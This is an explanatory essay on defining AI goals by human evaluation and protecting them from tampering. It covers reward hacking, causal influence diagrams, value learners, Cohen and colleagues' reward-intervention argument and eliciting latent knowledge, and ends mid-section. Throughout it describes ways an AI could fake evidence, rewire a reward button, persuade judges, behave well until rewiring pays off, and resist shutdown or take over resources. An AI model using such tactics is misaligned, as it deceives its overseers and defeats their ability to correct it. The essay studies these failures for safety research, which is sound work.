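# Defining an AI's goal by human evaluation, and keeping that goal safe from tampering

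## What does it mean to define an AI's goal by human evaluation?

Defining an AI's goal by human evaluation means giving the AI an objective that refers to people's judgements of outcomes, rather than a written definition of a good outcome. This approach suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot spell out what makes it good. However, the people who judge, and the cameras, forms and buttons they use, are part of the world the AI acts on. An AI that can affect them may be able to get a good evaluation without doing good work.

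Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the basic loop. At each time step an agent, which may be a robot or a program, takes an action in its environment and receives an observation, such as a camera image. The record of actions and observations so far is the history, and the agent's policy maps each history to probabilities for the next action. The agent also receives a reward, a single number, and its objective is to choose actions that make reward large over time. A reward function assigns a reward to each state of the environment, or to each history. Decision theorists use a similar concept, the utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how good it is. An agent with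 a utility function picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. An agent receives reward as a signal, but it can apply a utility function to predicted outcomes without receiving any signal.

In a game, the score can serve as the reward function. Elsewhere somebody has to write one, which is harder than it looks. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Even for this simple task, a fuller rule would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

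Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, take cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as their examples. It is unclear how to write either task as a function of a robot's sensor readings, and people cannot easily demonstrate a task for a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own. But they can watch two attempts and pick the better one, and the method needs no more than that. A person compares pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and a neural network learns a reward function that accounts for the choices. If the predicted rewards add up to A over the first clip and B over the second, the model puts the probability that the person prefers the first at

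e^A / (e^A + e^B),

so that equal totals mean a coin toss and a lead of one point means about 73%. The agent trains against this learned reward function while fresh comparisons keep correcting it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip.

Leike and colleagues say such methods rest on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They concede exceptions, such as questions answered with only yes or no, but expect the assumption to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation.

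### From the apricot to the verdict

*Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, describes designers who want an AI to put one apricot on a plate. A video camera points at the room, and a human observer presses a reward button on seeing an apricot on the plate. If the observer watches through that camera, the example contains a complete evaluation procedure, which is the whole process by which people, or tools acting for them, turn evidence about an outcome into a judgement. The verdict is the output the procedure actually produces, such as a button press here or a rating or number elsewhere. The chain from apricot to verdict has four links, and an AI could interfere at any of them.

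| Link | In the example | One way to tamper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | What lies on the plate | Put a convincing fake apricot there |
| Evidence | The camera picture | Tape a photograph of an apricot over the lens |
| Judgement | The observer's conclusion | Talk the observer into counting a plum |
| Recorded verdict | The button press and the signal it sends | Press the button, or rewire it |

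As long as the AI can only supply a real apricot, learning to get the reward means learning to supply apricots. The Arbital entry raises a concern about what happens when the AI has more options, and also turns it into a formal toy problem. The entry lists the fake apricot and then three attacks on the last link: taking over the button, changing how the button affects what the AI receives, and taking over the incoming signal.

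The middle links deserve as much attention, because interfering with them can take very little skill. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from AI research, retells a case from the 2017 preference experiments. A robot hand had to grasp objects while a person judged its success on a screen, from a single viewpoint. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. This required no plan to deceive anyone, because the robot started with random movements and came to repeat what people had preferred. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth.

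To illustrate the judgement link, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that can satisfy its users either by giving them useful directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both earn high reward. More generally, they argue that every task specification exists physically, whether in a computer's memory or in a human head, and that an agent acting in the real world may be able to change it.

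### Tampering and gaming

Tampering means influencing the evaluation procedure, its inputs or its recorded output in a way that breaks its link to the intended outcome. Agents often get undeserved reward without tampering. Dharna and colleagues describe the best-known case, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a finished race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish the course. The score counter worked correctly, but the agent exploited a bad rule written by the designers. In the running example, an agent could likewise earn undeserved reward with a rotten apricot. The picture would be accurate, the observer would be right that an apricot lies on the plate,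 and the button would work, but nobody had specified that the apricot should be fit to eat.

Gaming and tampering need different remedies, although Leike and colleagues treat both as forms of reward hacking, in which an agent gets more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines it. To address gaming, designers need a more accurate reward function. Tampering bypasses or changes the reward function, so accuracy may not help, and designers have to protect the feedback, the observations, the code and the memory register that holds the reward. A comment under the forum copy of *Specification gaming* likewise argues that even a reward function that captured the task perfectly would need protection against tampering with its implementation.

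It is not always clear when changing the evidence counts as tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, including the feedback that trains it, from tampering with its input. An agent tampers with the input when it changes how the facts that matter to the task relate to what the reward function observes, beyond the range the designers intended. Turning the camera a little may fall within that range, but covering the lens with a picture does not.

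This test sorts some cases well. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the dungeon game NetHack whose task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The agent stayed on the first level, killed and ate a yellow mold, and began to hallucinate, which in this game makes every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance. Often one of them eventually looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success then detected an Oracle next to the agent and counted the task as done, for an apparent success rate of 40%. The agent had changed what the check could detect, whereas the racing boat did not change the relationship between targets and points. Still, the test relies on what the designers took for granted. The standard mathematics of an agent and its environment does not label one part of the world as the evaluation and another as the task, and Everitt and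 colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to supply those labels.

Writers also use the terms "gaming" and "tampering" differently. Everitt and colleagues first exclude gaming from tampering, but later describe input tampering as a kind of gaming. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) treats reward tampering as "a specific, more troubling form of specification gaming", and compares it to hacking an employer's payroll system to add a zero to one's salary. Many writers call some of these cases "wireheading". The word goes back to experiments, published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. Everitt and colleagues mention it as a name for tampering with a reward function's code or output. Africa and Ting's *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies it to any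 manipulation of the measurement process. Both definitions cover an AI that seizes the reward button, but only the second covers one that tapes a photograph over the lens.

### Reading possible motives off a diagram

An AI that can tamper at some link may have no reason to do so. Researchers use causal influence diagrams to study what reasons it might have. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines such a diagram as a graph of arrows without loops. Each node is a decision, a utility or another relevant variable, and the agent maximises the expected sum of the utilities. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Any other arrow means that one thing may directly influence another.

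For the apricot, the intended route looks like this:

action → plate → picture → judgement → verdict

For now, we treat the verdict as the objective, although a goal that refers to human evaluation can also mean doing what the evaluation would endorse. The diagram must also include the arrows that the designers would rather not have, which run from the action directly to the picture (the taped photograph), the judgement (the persuasion) and the verdict (the rewired button). The fake apricot needs no extra arrow because it affects the verdict through the intended route.

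An instrumental goal is something an agent has reason to bring about only because it helps the agent's final goal. Influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path, one that follows the arrows, from a decision to the objective. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) notes that an agent cannot affect X, intentionally or otherwise, if no path leads from its decision to X. The weather outside is an example. If no path leads from X to the objective, affecting X does not help the agent achieve it. This is true of the observer's mood after work, unless that mood carries over into tomorrow's button presses.

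*Agent Incentives* makes "having a reason" exact with a thought experiment. Keep the agent's best policy in place, but set X to the value it would have taken under some other decision d. Write U for the agent's utility and U(X_d) for its utility after that one change. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where both averages take into account what the agent knows when it decides. The paper proves that a diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive if and only if the path exists. "Admits" is weaker than "has". Without a path there is no incentive, whatever the numbers. With a path, some choice of numbers produces an incentive, but the real ones may not: an observer whom nobody can talk round leaves the arrow from action to judgement idle. A path therefore shows a possible incentive, never an actual one. Side effects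 fall outside the rule altogether. An AI might knock over a vase on the way to the plate every single time and still have no instrumental goal concerning vases.

Designers can use the rule to look for a better objective. The same paper considers a system that chooses posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may gain by changing those opinions, perhaps with posts that stir up strong emotions. If the designers instead reward the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences, changes in the user's opinions no longer affect the reward, and the possible incentive to cause them disappears. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click and its predictions don't reflect the effects of earlier posts.

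All of this assumes that the diagram has the right arrows. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) warn in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that a diagram is often an approximation, and that an agent may find an influence the designers left out. They point to a Super Mario game in which the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to hack its reward. A diagram with no arrow from the player's moves to the scoring mechanism would wrongly rule out this kind of tampering.

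Africa and Ting give conditions under which a possible incentive to manipulate becomes an actual one. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts a reward t steps ahead by a factor γ^t, with γ below 1. Suppose also that some manipulating action is always available and always yields an expected reward of 1, while honest work yields at most r per step, with r below 1. Manipulating forever is then worth 1/(1 − γ), while working honestly once and doing whatever is best afterwards is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Manipulating forever is therefore better by at least 1 − r, so an agent that maximises this reward manipulates from the first step, however patient it is. The argument relies on the strong premises that manipulation never fails and that nobody ever takes the button away.

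Africa and Ting tested what happens when designers cut the path from grade to reward. Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, performed simple tasks and graded their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In the other, the models still graded themselves in the same way, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality. On one-sentence summaries, self-grades exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when it was not. On arithmetic and on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where the right answer is clear, the gap in the second condition was close to zero or negative. Africa and Ting attribute the remaining inflation on summaries to ordinary overconfidence, which needs no incentive, so the path rule cannot exclude it.

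## How does following the evaluation differ from obtaining its verdict?

An AI that serves apricots to an observer with a button could be trying to get the button pressed or to provide an apricot that meets the observer's standard. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), illustrates the difference with two calculators. Someone presses 2, + and 3 on each. The first calculator computes the answer to "What is 2 + 3?", while the second computes the answer to "What will this calculator output after someone presses 2, + and 3?" The first is right only if it returns 5, but the second would be right whether it returned 5, 7 or 400, because whatever it returns is the correct answer to its question.

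Suppose a bad solder joint makes both calculators display 7. The arithmetic calculator now has a fault that needs repair, but the self-referring calculator is still correct.

Goals that refer to human evaluation divide in the same way. The procedure goal is to bring about outcomes that the evaluation procedure, used as a standard, would endorse. The verdict goal is to bring about favourable verdicts, however they are produced. An AI that seizes the button achieves the verdict goal but fails at the procedure goal.

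Philosophers of language draw a similar distinction between using a word and mentioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates it with two sentences. In "Jim went to Paris", the speaker uses the word "Jim" to talk about a person. In "'Jim' has three letters", the speaker mentions the word to talk about the word itself. Swapping in an equivalent expression helps to tell the cases apart. A bachelor is an unmarried man, but "bachelor" has eight letters and "unmarried man" does not. Philosophers still dispute exactly where the line runs, but the rough distinction is enough for the apricot example. An AI with the procedure goal uses the observer's standard to decide what belongs on the plate, and it could carry on unchanged if a bell replaced the button, whereas the verdict goal is about this particular button.

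### Dewey's two agents

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, compares two kinds of agent that differ in this respect. Both choose an action by predicting histories. Let h be a complete history up to some final step m, and let P(h | a) be the agent's probability for h if it takes action a now, at step k. A reinforcement learner picks the action with the highest value of

Σ_h P(h | a) · (r_k + … + r_m),

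where r_k to r_m are the rewards that h contains from now on. An observation-utility maximizer picks the action with the highest value of

Σ_h P(h | a) · U(h),

where U is a utility function that the agent itself applies to each predicted history.

Suppose an agent's history shows that it rewired the button, received a reward of 1 at every later step, and left the plate empty. A reinforcement learner gives this history a high total because it adds up the rewards. A utility function U for apricots assigns the same history 0, because the history includes the rewiring and a long run of pictures of an empty plate. The history also includes the rewards, but U does not have to count them.

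*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the observation-utility maximizer after describing failed attempts to protect a reward button. A capable AI can get more reward by seizing the button than by working out what its programmers want, so the programmers might build the button into the agent as a sealed box that issues rewards. The box could be intelligent enough to work out what rewards people would want to give, and could even punish attempts to modify it. An agent that understands this arrangement still has a motive to take control of the box, because its goal is high output from the box. The agent loses that motive if it uses the box to score the predicted outcomes of its plans, because the box as it works today would give a low score to a plan to hack it.

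Both designs use the same box, but in one the agent's goal mentions the box's output, and in the other the agent uses the box to assess its plans. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the trouble may be a kind of use/mention violation, in which something goes wrong when a goal refers to the utility function indirectly. They add that this diagnosis does not obviously lead to a solution. Nobody has a box that scores outcomes as people would, and what Demski calls the hard problem is getting an AI to serve people's values without giving it a motive to manipulate those people.

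Writing down a utility function does not by itself avoid the verdict goal, either. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) expresses a reinforcement learner as an agent whose utility for a history is the latest reward in it, so a reinforcement learner also maximises a utility function over histories. If a designer defines U(h) as the number of button presses in h, the AI still has the verdict goal.

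Dewey holds that in the real world reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. This is true of an agent that plans by the reinforcement learner's formula, but the formula does not show whether a system trained with rewards ends up planning that way.

### When nobody can write the standard down

People usually cannot supply U, which is why they wanted to refer to human evaluation. In Yudkowsky's calculator story, the arithmetic calculator can build an AI but cannot inspect its own transistors or print out the question it computes, so the AI has to examine the calculator to find the question. If the AI's utility function assigns 1 whenever the AI answers whatever question the calculator computes, the problem of the self-referring calculator returns, because the AI can do well by changing that question.

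Dewey's answer is an agent called a value learner, which is uncertain about which utility function is the right one. It picks the action with the highest value of

Σ_h P(h | a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h),

where P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right function, given everything in history h. The designers must provide the rule behind P(U | h), which amounts to saying what counts as evidence about the utility function.

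Under such a rule, a button press can be evidence about the goal without being the goal. Suppose the agent thinks the observer is equally likely to want an apricot or a plum. If the observer presses the button on seeing an apricot but not on seeing a plum, apricots become more likely. If the history shows that the agent pressed the button itself, a sensible rule does not change the probabilities, because that press carries no information about what the observer wants.

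The agent weighs utility functions by what it will know at the end of h, not by what it knows today. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains why with the example of a drone that delivers a sandwich. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and the drone can check which, but checking reduces utility by a small amount c. Delivery to the right place has utility 1, and delivery to the wrong place has utility 0. With today's even odds, any delivery has an expected utility of 1/2 whether or not the drone has checked, so checking seems only to lose c. With the odds the drone will have after checking, the delivery has a utility of 1 − c, so checking is worthwhile whenever c is below 1/2.

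According to the post, an agent cannot improve its score by altering a piece of hardware, even though future events determine which utility function counts, because the update rule is an abstract part of the calculation. The inner sum, Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h), assigns one number to each history, so it is itself a utility function. A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximizer with a more complicated U.

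However, this protection depends on how good the rule is. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) considers an agent that learns its values by asking people questions. The agent could influence the answers by choosing whom to ask, or by waiting until people were tired. A rule that took every answer at face value would reward the agent for doing so.

### The two goals in numbers

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a compact notation for when the two goals diverge. A judge assigns the state s an inner reward u(s). A chess judge, for example, gives 1 if the agent wins, −1 if it loses and 0 otherwise. The agent receives d(u(s)), where d describes any change to the signal before it reaches the agent. As long as d leaves the signal unchanged, maximising one quantity also maximises the other. If the agent sets its sensor to always report 1, it receives 1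 for every game, including the ones it loses.

The same split appears in an example with apricots, using invented numbers. An AI has one afternoon. It can order an apricot from a shop, which puts one on the plate with probability 0.9, or search the kitchen, which does so with probability 0.6. The observer would endorse any outcome with a real apricot on the plate. When there is one, the observer presses the button 95% of the time and misses the other 5% by looking away. When there isn't one, the observer never presses it. The AI can also rewire the button to send the signal by itself. This works with probability 0.99, and if it fails, the button works as before.

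Under the procedure goal, a plan's score is the chance that it leads to an outcome the observer would endorse if given a true description of that outcome, while under the verdict goal it is the chance that the signal arrives.

| Plan | Score under the procedure goal | Score under the verdict goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order from the shop | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| Search the kitchen | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
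| Rewire the button | 0 | 0.99 |
| Rewire the button and order from the shop | 0.90 | 0.999 |

If the AI can only order, search or do nothing, both goals rank ordering first, searching second and doing nothing last. The inattentive observer makes the scores differ slightly, but the AI's choice is the same. *Reward button alignment* relies on this kind of agreement. It considers an AI that wants its button pressed, and assumes enough security around the button and the people that the AI has no feasible way past it. It also says that the AIs that really matter are more powerful ones, which could seize the button or brainwash people.

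Once the AI can rewire the button, the two goals rank plans differently. Rewiring alone ranks above every honest plan under the verdict goal, but ties with doing nothing under the procedure goal. Under the verdict goal, rewiring also removes nearly all of the AI's reason to deliver fruit. Ordering an apricot raises the chance of a signal by 0.855 when the button is intact but by less than 0.01 after the rewiring, so even a small delivery charge could outweigh the gain.

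The bottom row shows a limit of the procedure goal. Rewiring the button and ordering an apricot scores 0.90, the same as ordering alone, so an AI with this goal is indifferent to whether the button is rewired. If the observer cares about the button as well as the plate, the standard has to cover both.

The result also depends heavily on whether the AI evaluates "a true description". Suppose the AI can put a convincing wax apricot on the plate with probability 0.98. An observer who knew it was wax would reject it, so the plan scores 0. But if the AI applies the observer's standard to the predicted camera picture alone, the wax apricot scores 0.98, higher than the shop plan. Under the procedure goal, the AI would then favor deceiving the camera. Dewey's histories help a little because they record the agent's actions as well as the pictures, so U can give a lower score to a history in which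 the agent fetched wax.

An AI that behaves well for a long time may still have the verdict goal. Suppose the AI has the job for ten afternoons, and people would discover a rewired button overnight and dismiss the AI. If it rewires the button on the first afternoon, it can expect 0.99 signals in total. If it orders from the shop on all ten afternoons, it can expect 8.55. It can expect slightly more, 8.685, if it orders from the shop for nine afternoons and rewires the button on the tenth. Under the procedure goal, this late switch would be worse than ordering every afternoon, because it would lower the expected number of apricots from 9 to 8.1.

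*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes this argument on a larger scale. If an AI maximises all its future reward and could write a high value into the memory location that holds the reward, it also has reason to keep people from switching it off or undoing the change. If discovery would get it shut down, it would have to wait until it had a workable plan for taking over. Until then, it might do its work only to avoid suspicion.

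### Which evaluation procedure?

The apricot observer had one fixed standard. Real people change their minds, sometimes because of what an AI does, and then "what the procedure would endorse" can mean several things. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food.

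The goal might refer to the evaluation in force when Alice gives her first instruction, in which case the assistant refuses the fast food. But this can hold people to views they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may go on encouraging these patterns even if the user would later have questioned them. The goal might instead refer to the evaluation in force at the time of each new decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, one version of an agent with this kind of goal has no reason to tamper with its reward function.

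The goal might instead refer to the evaluation as it will be in the future. People often judge better in hindsight, which is a reason to let the later Alice decide. But an assistant trained for her future satisfaction may find it easier to soothe her worries about health than to keep urging her to eat well, and Alice may end up truly satisfied. The assistant would then have tampered with Alice's judgment as the other AI tampered with the wiring, even though it never touched a button or falsified a report. On this reading, the procedure goal comes close to the verdict goal, because the AI can influence the standard it must meet. Yudkowsky's extreme case is an AI that makes its programmer want something easy to create, such as iron atoms. *Value learners & wireheading* proposes a quick test for this weakness, which asks whether the AI would gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human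 brains.

A third possibility is to use the evaluation as it would have been without the AI's interference. The fast food is then fine if Alice would have relaxed her diet anyway, but not if she came to accept it only because the assistant soothed her. Carroll and colleagues compare against an AI that does nothing, while Everitt and colleagues compare against a fixed "safe" policy, which may include asking the user for instructions. Either way, the AI has to predict a course of events that never happens. This approach also excludes good influence along with bad. If the assistant changed Alice's mind by teaching her something true about nutrition, her better-informed view would not count.

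An AI's goal could be defined by the evaluation people would give after ideal reflection. The philosopher David Lewis proposes a similar definition of value in *Dispositional theories of value* (online 2009), where something is a value, roughly, if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis then asks which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Perfect knowledge alone may not be enough, since Alice might know everything about her arteries and still order the fast food. An AI's designers would have to answer both questions before the goal had a definite meaning.

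Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including versions of all four readings, and found that each can either encourage undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be very useful. They also point out that the same mathematical model can describe influence that seems sinister or welcome, depending on the story told about it. We therefore cannot always derive the right reading from the model, and somebody has to choose it on moral grounds.

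## Can feedback alone teach an AI which of the two goals is meant?

Suppose the designers have made that moral choice and want the procedure goal, with one observer and one fixed standard. They plan to teach the AI this goal by training it on the observer's feedback. This is difficult because the feedback consists of verdicts.

Imagine a log of a thousand afternoons on which the AI could not touch the button, the camera or the observer, and the observer never made a mistake. Each line records whether an apricot lay on the plate and whether the button went down. Either both happened or neither did. A learner could explain the rewards by the apricots or by the button presses, and both explanations fit every line. By Bayes' rule,

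odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | apricots) / P(data | presses),

and the fraction is 1. A million more afternoons of this kind would leave it at 1, so any preference the learner has between the explanations at the end comes from somewhere other than the log.

The observer's mistakes can make the evidence favor the button explanation. If the observer takes a phone call every day at three and never presses the button during it, the log will contain apricots that received no reward. The apricot explanation needs an exception for three o'clock to fit those entries, but the button explanation doesn't.

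### A toy problem with clamped actions

Arbital's toy problem expresses the apricot case in symbols. Variables E_1 to E_n describe the environment at each time step, and E_1 is 1 when an apricot is on the plate. The AI cannot observe these variables directly. It receives a reward R and a signal S, which is a complicated function of the variables and represents the camera picture. Its action A is a list of numbers that affects the next state of the environment.

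In the first phase of training, the designers restrict the AI's action, for instance by clipping each number to between 0 and 0.5. The AI can then influence only E_1 to E_m. The variables from E_(m+1) to E_n stay at zero, so R = E_1. In the second phase, the designers lift the restriction and the AI can influence the other variables too. Some non-zero values of those variables produce reward with no apricot on the plate, and are easier to reach than fetching an apricot. For example, a robot arm might be able to lift fruit at half power but break open the casing of the reward button only at full power. The Arbital entry predicts that an AI trained with standard methods would learn to fetch apricots in the first phase and switch to the easier source of reward in the second, but it presents this prediction as untested.

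Freezing the AI at the end of the first phase would prevent the switch, but a solution must also have the AI use its extra power to supply apricots more effectively. The designers also may not give the AI a sensor that nothing can obstruct. If one number in S always equalled E_1, the AI could pass the test by maximising that number, but this approach would fail as soon as the AI could put a television screen in front of the sensor.

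The entry sketches two approaches. In one, the designers treat the apricot as a hidden cause of the camera picture, identify that cause while the AI is still passive, and make it the goal. In the other, they repeatedly widen the AI's range of action, each time opening up a new and easier way to get R without an apricot. During the early widenings, a second signal, Q, marks such rewards as fake. Later they switch Q off and see whether the AI has learned a general lesson. Yudkowsky comments there that the second approach is much closer to something people could try, but might teach only a narrow habit of not interfering with one's own reward. If a stranger started meddling with the button, Yudkowsky would have more hope that an AI whose goal was the hidden cause would keep producing apricots.

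### The magic box

The AI in the toy problem comes across the easier reward once that reward is within reach, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for it. Their thought experiment gives the designers a perfect evaluator, a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a full model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect that number.

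Cohen explains the next step in an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent can form a distal hypothesis, that reward equals the number on the box, and a proximal one, that reward equals the number the camera captures. Both fit everything the agent has observed so far, but it can test them by writing a 1 on a sheet of paper and holding the sheet between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent receives a reward of 1, the distal hypothesis is false.

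No experiment could rule out the possibility that the reward itself is the goal, because every reward the agent receives reaches it through the channel. When people send a high reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them. Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute that".

An agent that accepts the proximal hypothesis and plans far ahead aims to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. Cohen and Hutter, writing for The Conversation, list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the threats to the camera. The agent could always use more energy to reduce these risks a little further, so it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

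The conclusion depends on six assumptions. Cohen discusses them, and ways they could fail, in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | A case where it could fail |
| --- | --- |
| It forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as people do | A narrow task that needs no theory of where reward comes from |
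| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | An agent built to be pessimistic about the unknown, or held close to imitating people |
| It has no large built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis | An agent that has only ever seen chess boards |
| It can test the hypotheses, and the test costs little according to both | An agent that cares only about the next few rewards, or has stopped learning |
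| With a rich enough range of actions, it can probably do whatever theory does not rule out | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
| It can probably beat a weaker player at any game that can be won | An agent not much more capable than people |

The assumptions about what the agent can achieve and whom it can beat affect how bad the disaster would be, but they have much less bearing on whether feedback can teach the intended goal. An agent that covers a camera in a laboratory has already learned the wrong goal.

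Some invented numbers show how rational planning, bias and cost work together. Say honest work keeps the box at 0.6, and the test costs the agent one step's reward. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent can then get 1 at every later step, a gain of 0.4 each time. With T steps left and probability p for the proximal hypothesis, the test is worthwhile when

p · 0.4 · (T − 1) > 0.6, or p · (T − 1) > 1.5.

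An agent with five steps left would run the test only if p were above 0.375. At p = 0.01, it would need more than 151 steps left, and at one in a billion, more than 1.5 billion. So a short horizon easily prevents the test, but preventing it in an agent that plans over the long term requires an enormous bias.

Such a bias is plausible in chess. The hypothesis "The world is a chess board and reward comes from winning" is far simpler than one about planet Earth, a computer that simulates chess and a memory cell that records the result. But an agent that does economic work has to model computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. Even with deliberately optimistic estimates, Cohen's essay gives only a 25% chance that this bias would protect at least 35% of the very advanced agents whose developers made no special effort to avoid the problem.

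One of the podcast's hosts suggested creating the bias through training, by holding up the sheet of paper a few times and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. This is close to Arbital's signal Q. Cohen answered that the "does not count" signal also has to reach the agent physically. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless somebody has pressed the cancel button", which is a little more complex but still fits all the data. Enough changes like this might make the hypothesis too complex for the agent ever to consider, and Cohen would like people to investigate this.

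The argument also relies on the agent treating reward as evidence about what it should pursue. An agent that already cared about the state of the world could run the paper test and conclude only that paper in front of the camera produces false readings. On Hear This Idea, Cohen responds to a related objection from Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target*, which is that training uses reward to select among agents, and the agents it selects need not want reward. Cohen describes an agent that keeps landing in unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it must work out from the score what counts as success and then pursue that. Cohen argues that an agent with this strategy will consider using it elsewhere too.

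The reply establishes that a very general agent must be able to find out what produces reward and act on what it finds. But a person can play a game for points without wanting points for their own sake, or wanting to get them by editing the score file. The six assumptions do not settle whether a trained agent would carry the strategy over from games to its own reward channel. That depends on how training generalises, and tests on real models can provide evidence about it.

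### Asking the AI what it knows

If the AI can predict whether a plan would fool the camera, perhaps people could simply ask it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines this idea. Its example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video the model rates highly.

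Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the video would still look fine. But to predict what a hacked camera will show, the predictor must somehow represent the hack. The designers would therefore train a second part, the reporter, with access to the predictor's internal calculations, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for simple cases, so the designers would train the reporter on those and hope that it also answers truthfully in the hard ones.

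Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. They model both the predictor and the human as Bayes nets, which are graphs that show which variables depend on which and can be used to calculate how likely each variable's values are. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's net has one for where the diamond is. The direct translator, the honest reporter, converts the predictor's conclusions into the human's variables. The human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions to calculate what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

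In every simple case, the person who sees the video is right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss (the error score that training reduces). If a thief leaves a convincing fake, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". A search that relied on the simulator would again favour plans that fool people. The two reporters closely match the two goals, because the translator applies human concepts to the world and the simulator predicts the human verdict.

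An obvious remedy is to collect data on which the two reporters disagree. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways of doing this and find a counterexample to each:

- A person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. Someone who exploited one of a hundred software flaws knows which one, even if the observers never thought of it. But a simulator could imitate an observer who checks all hundred.
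- AI assistants teach the operator new science, which allows for tricks that no unaided person would understand. A simulator could then imitate the best-informed person that the training budget can produce. It would still miss tampering based on facts that the predictor learned and the scientists did not.
- People adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. That model may contain no variable for "diamond" at all, and then nobody knows how to use it to label the answers.

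Christiano and colleagues reject a training method once they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that keep working however capable AI becomes. Their counterexamples therefore show that training could produce a simulator, but not how often it would. They conclude that better data is not enough by itself and that designers also need a way to make training favour the translator.

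### The impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem with causal influence diagrams. An AI gives an answer D to a question about some variable Y, such as whether a piece of code is correct. An evaluator forms a best guess E about Y and rewards the AI's answer if D matches E.

- A distribution describes one way the environment can behave. Training covers a set S of distributions, and deployment may bring others.
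- An agent is robustly capable on S if it follows an optimal policy under every distribution in S.
- An answer y is honest if, given what the agent observes, no other value of Y is more probable according to the agent's own model of the world. It is truthful if Y really equals y.
- An evaluation simulator answers with the evaluator's best guess.
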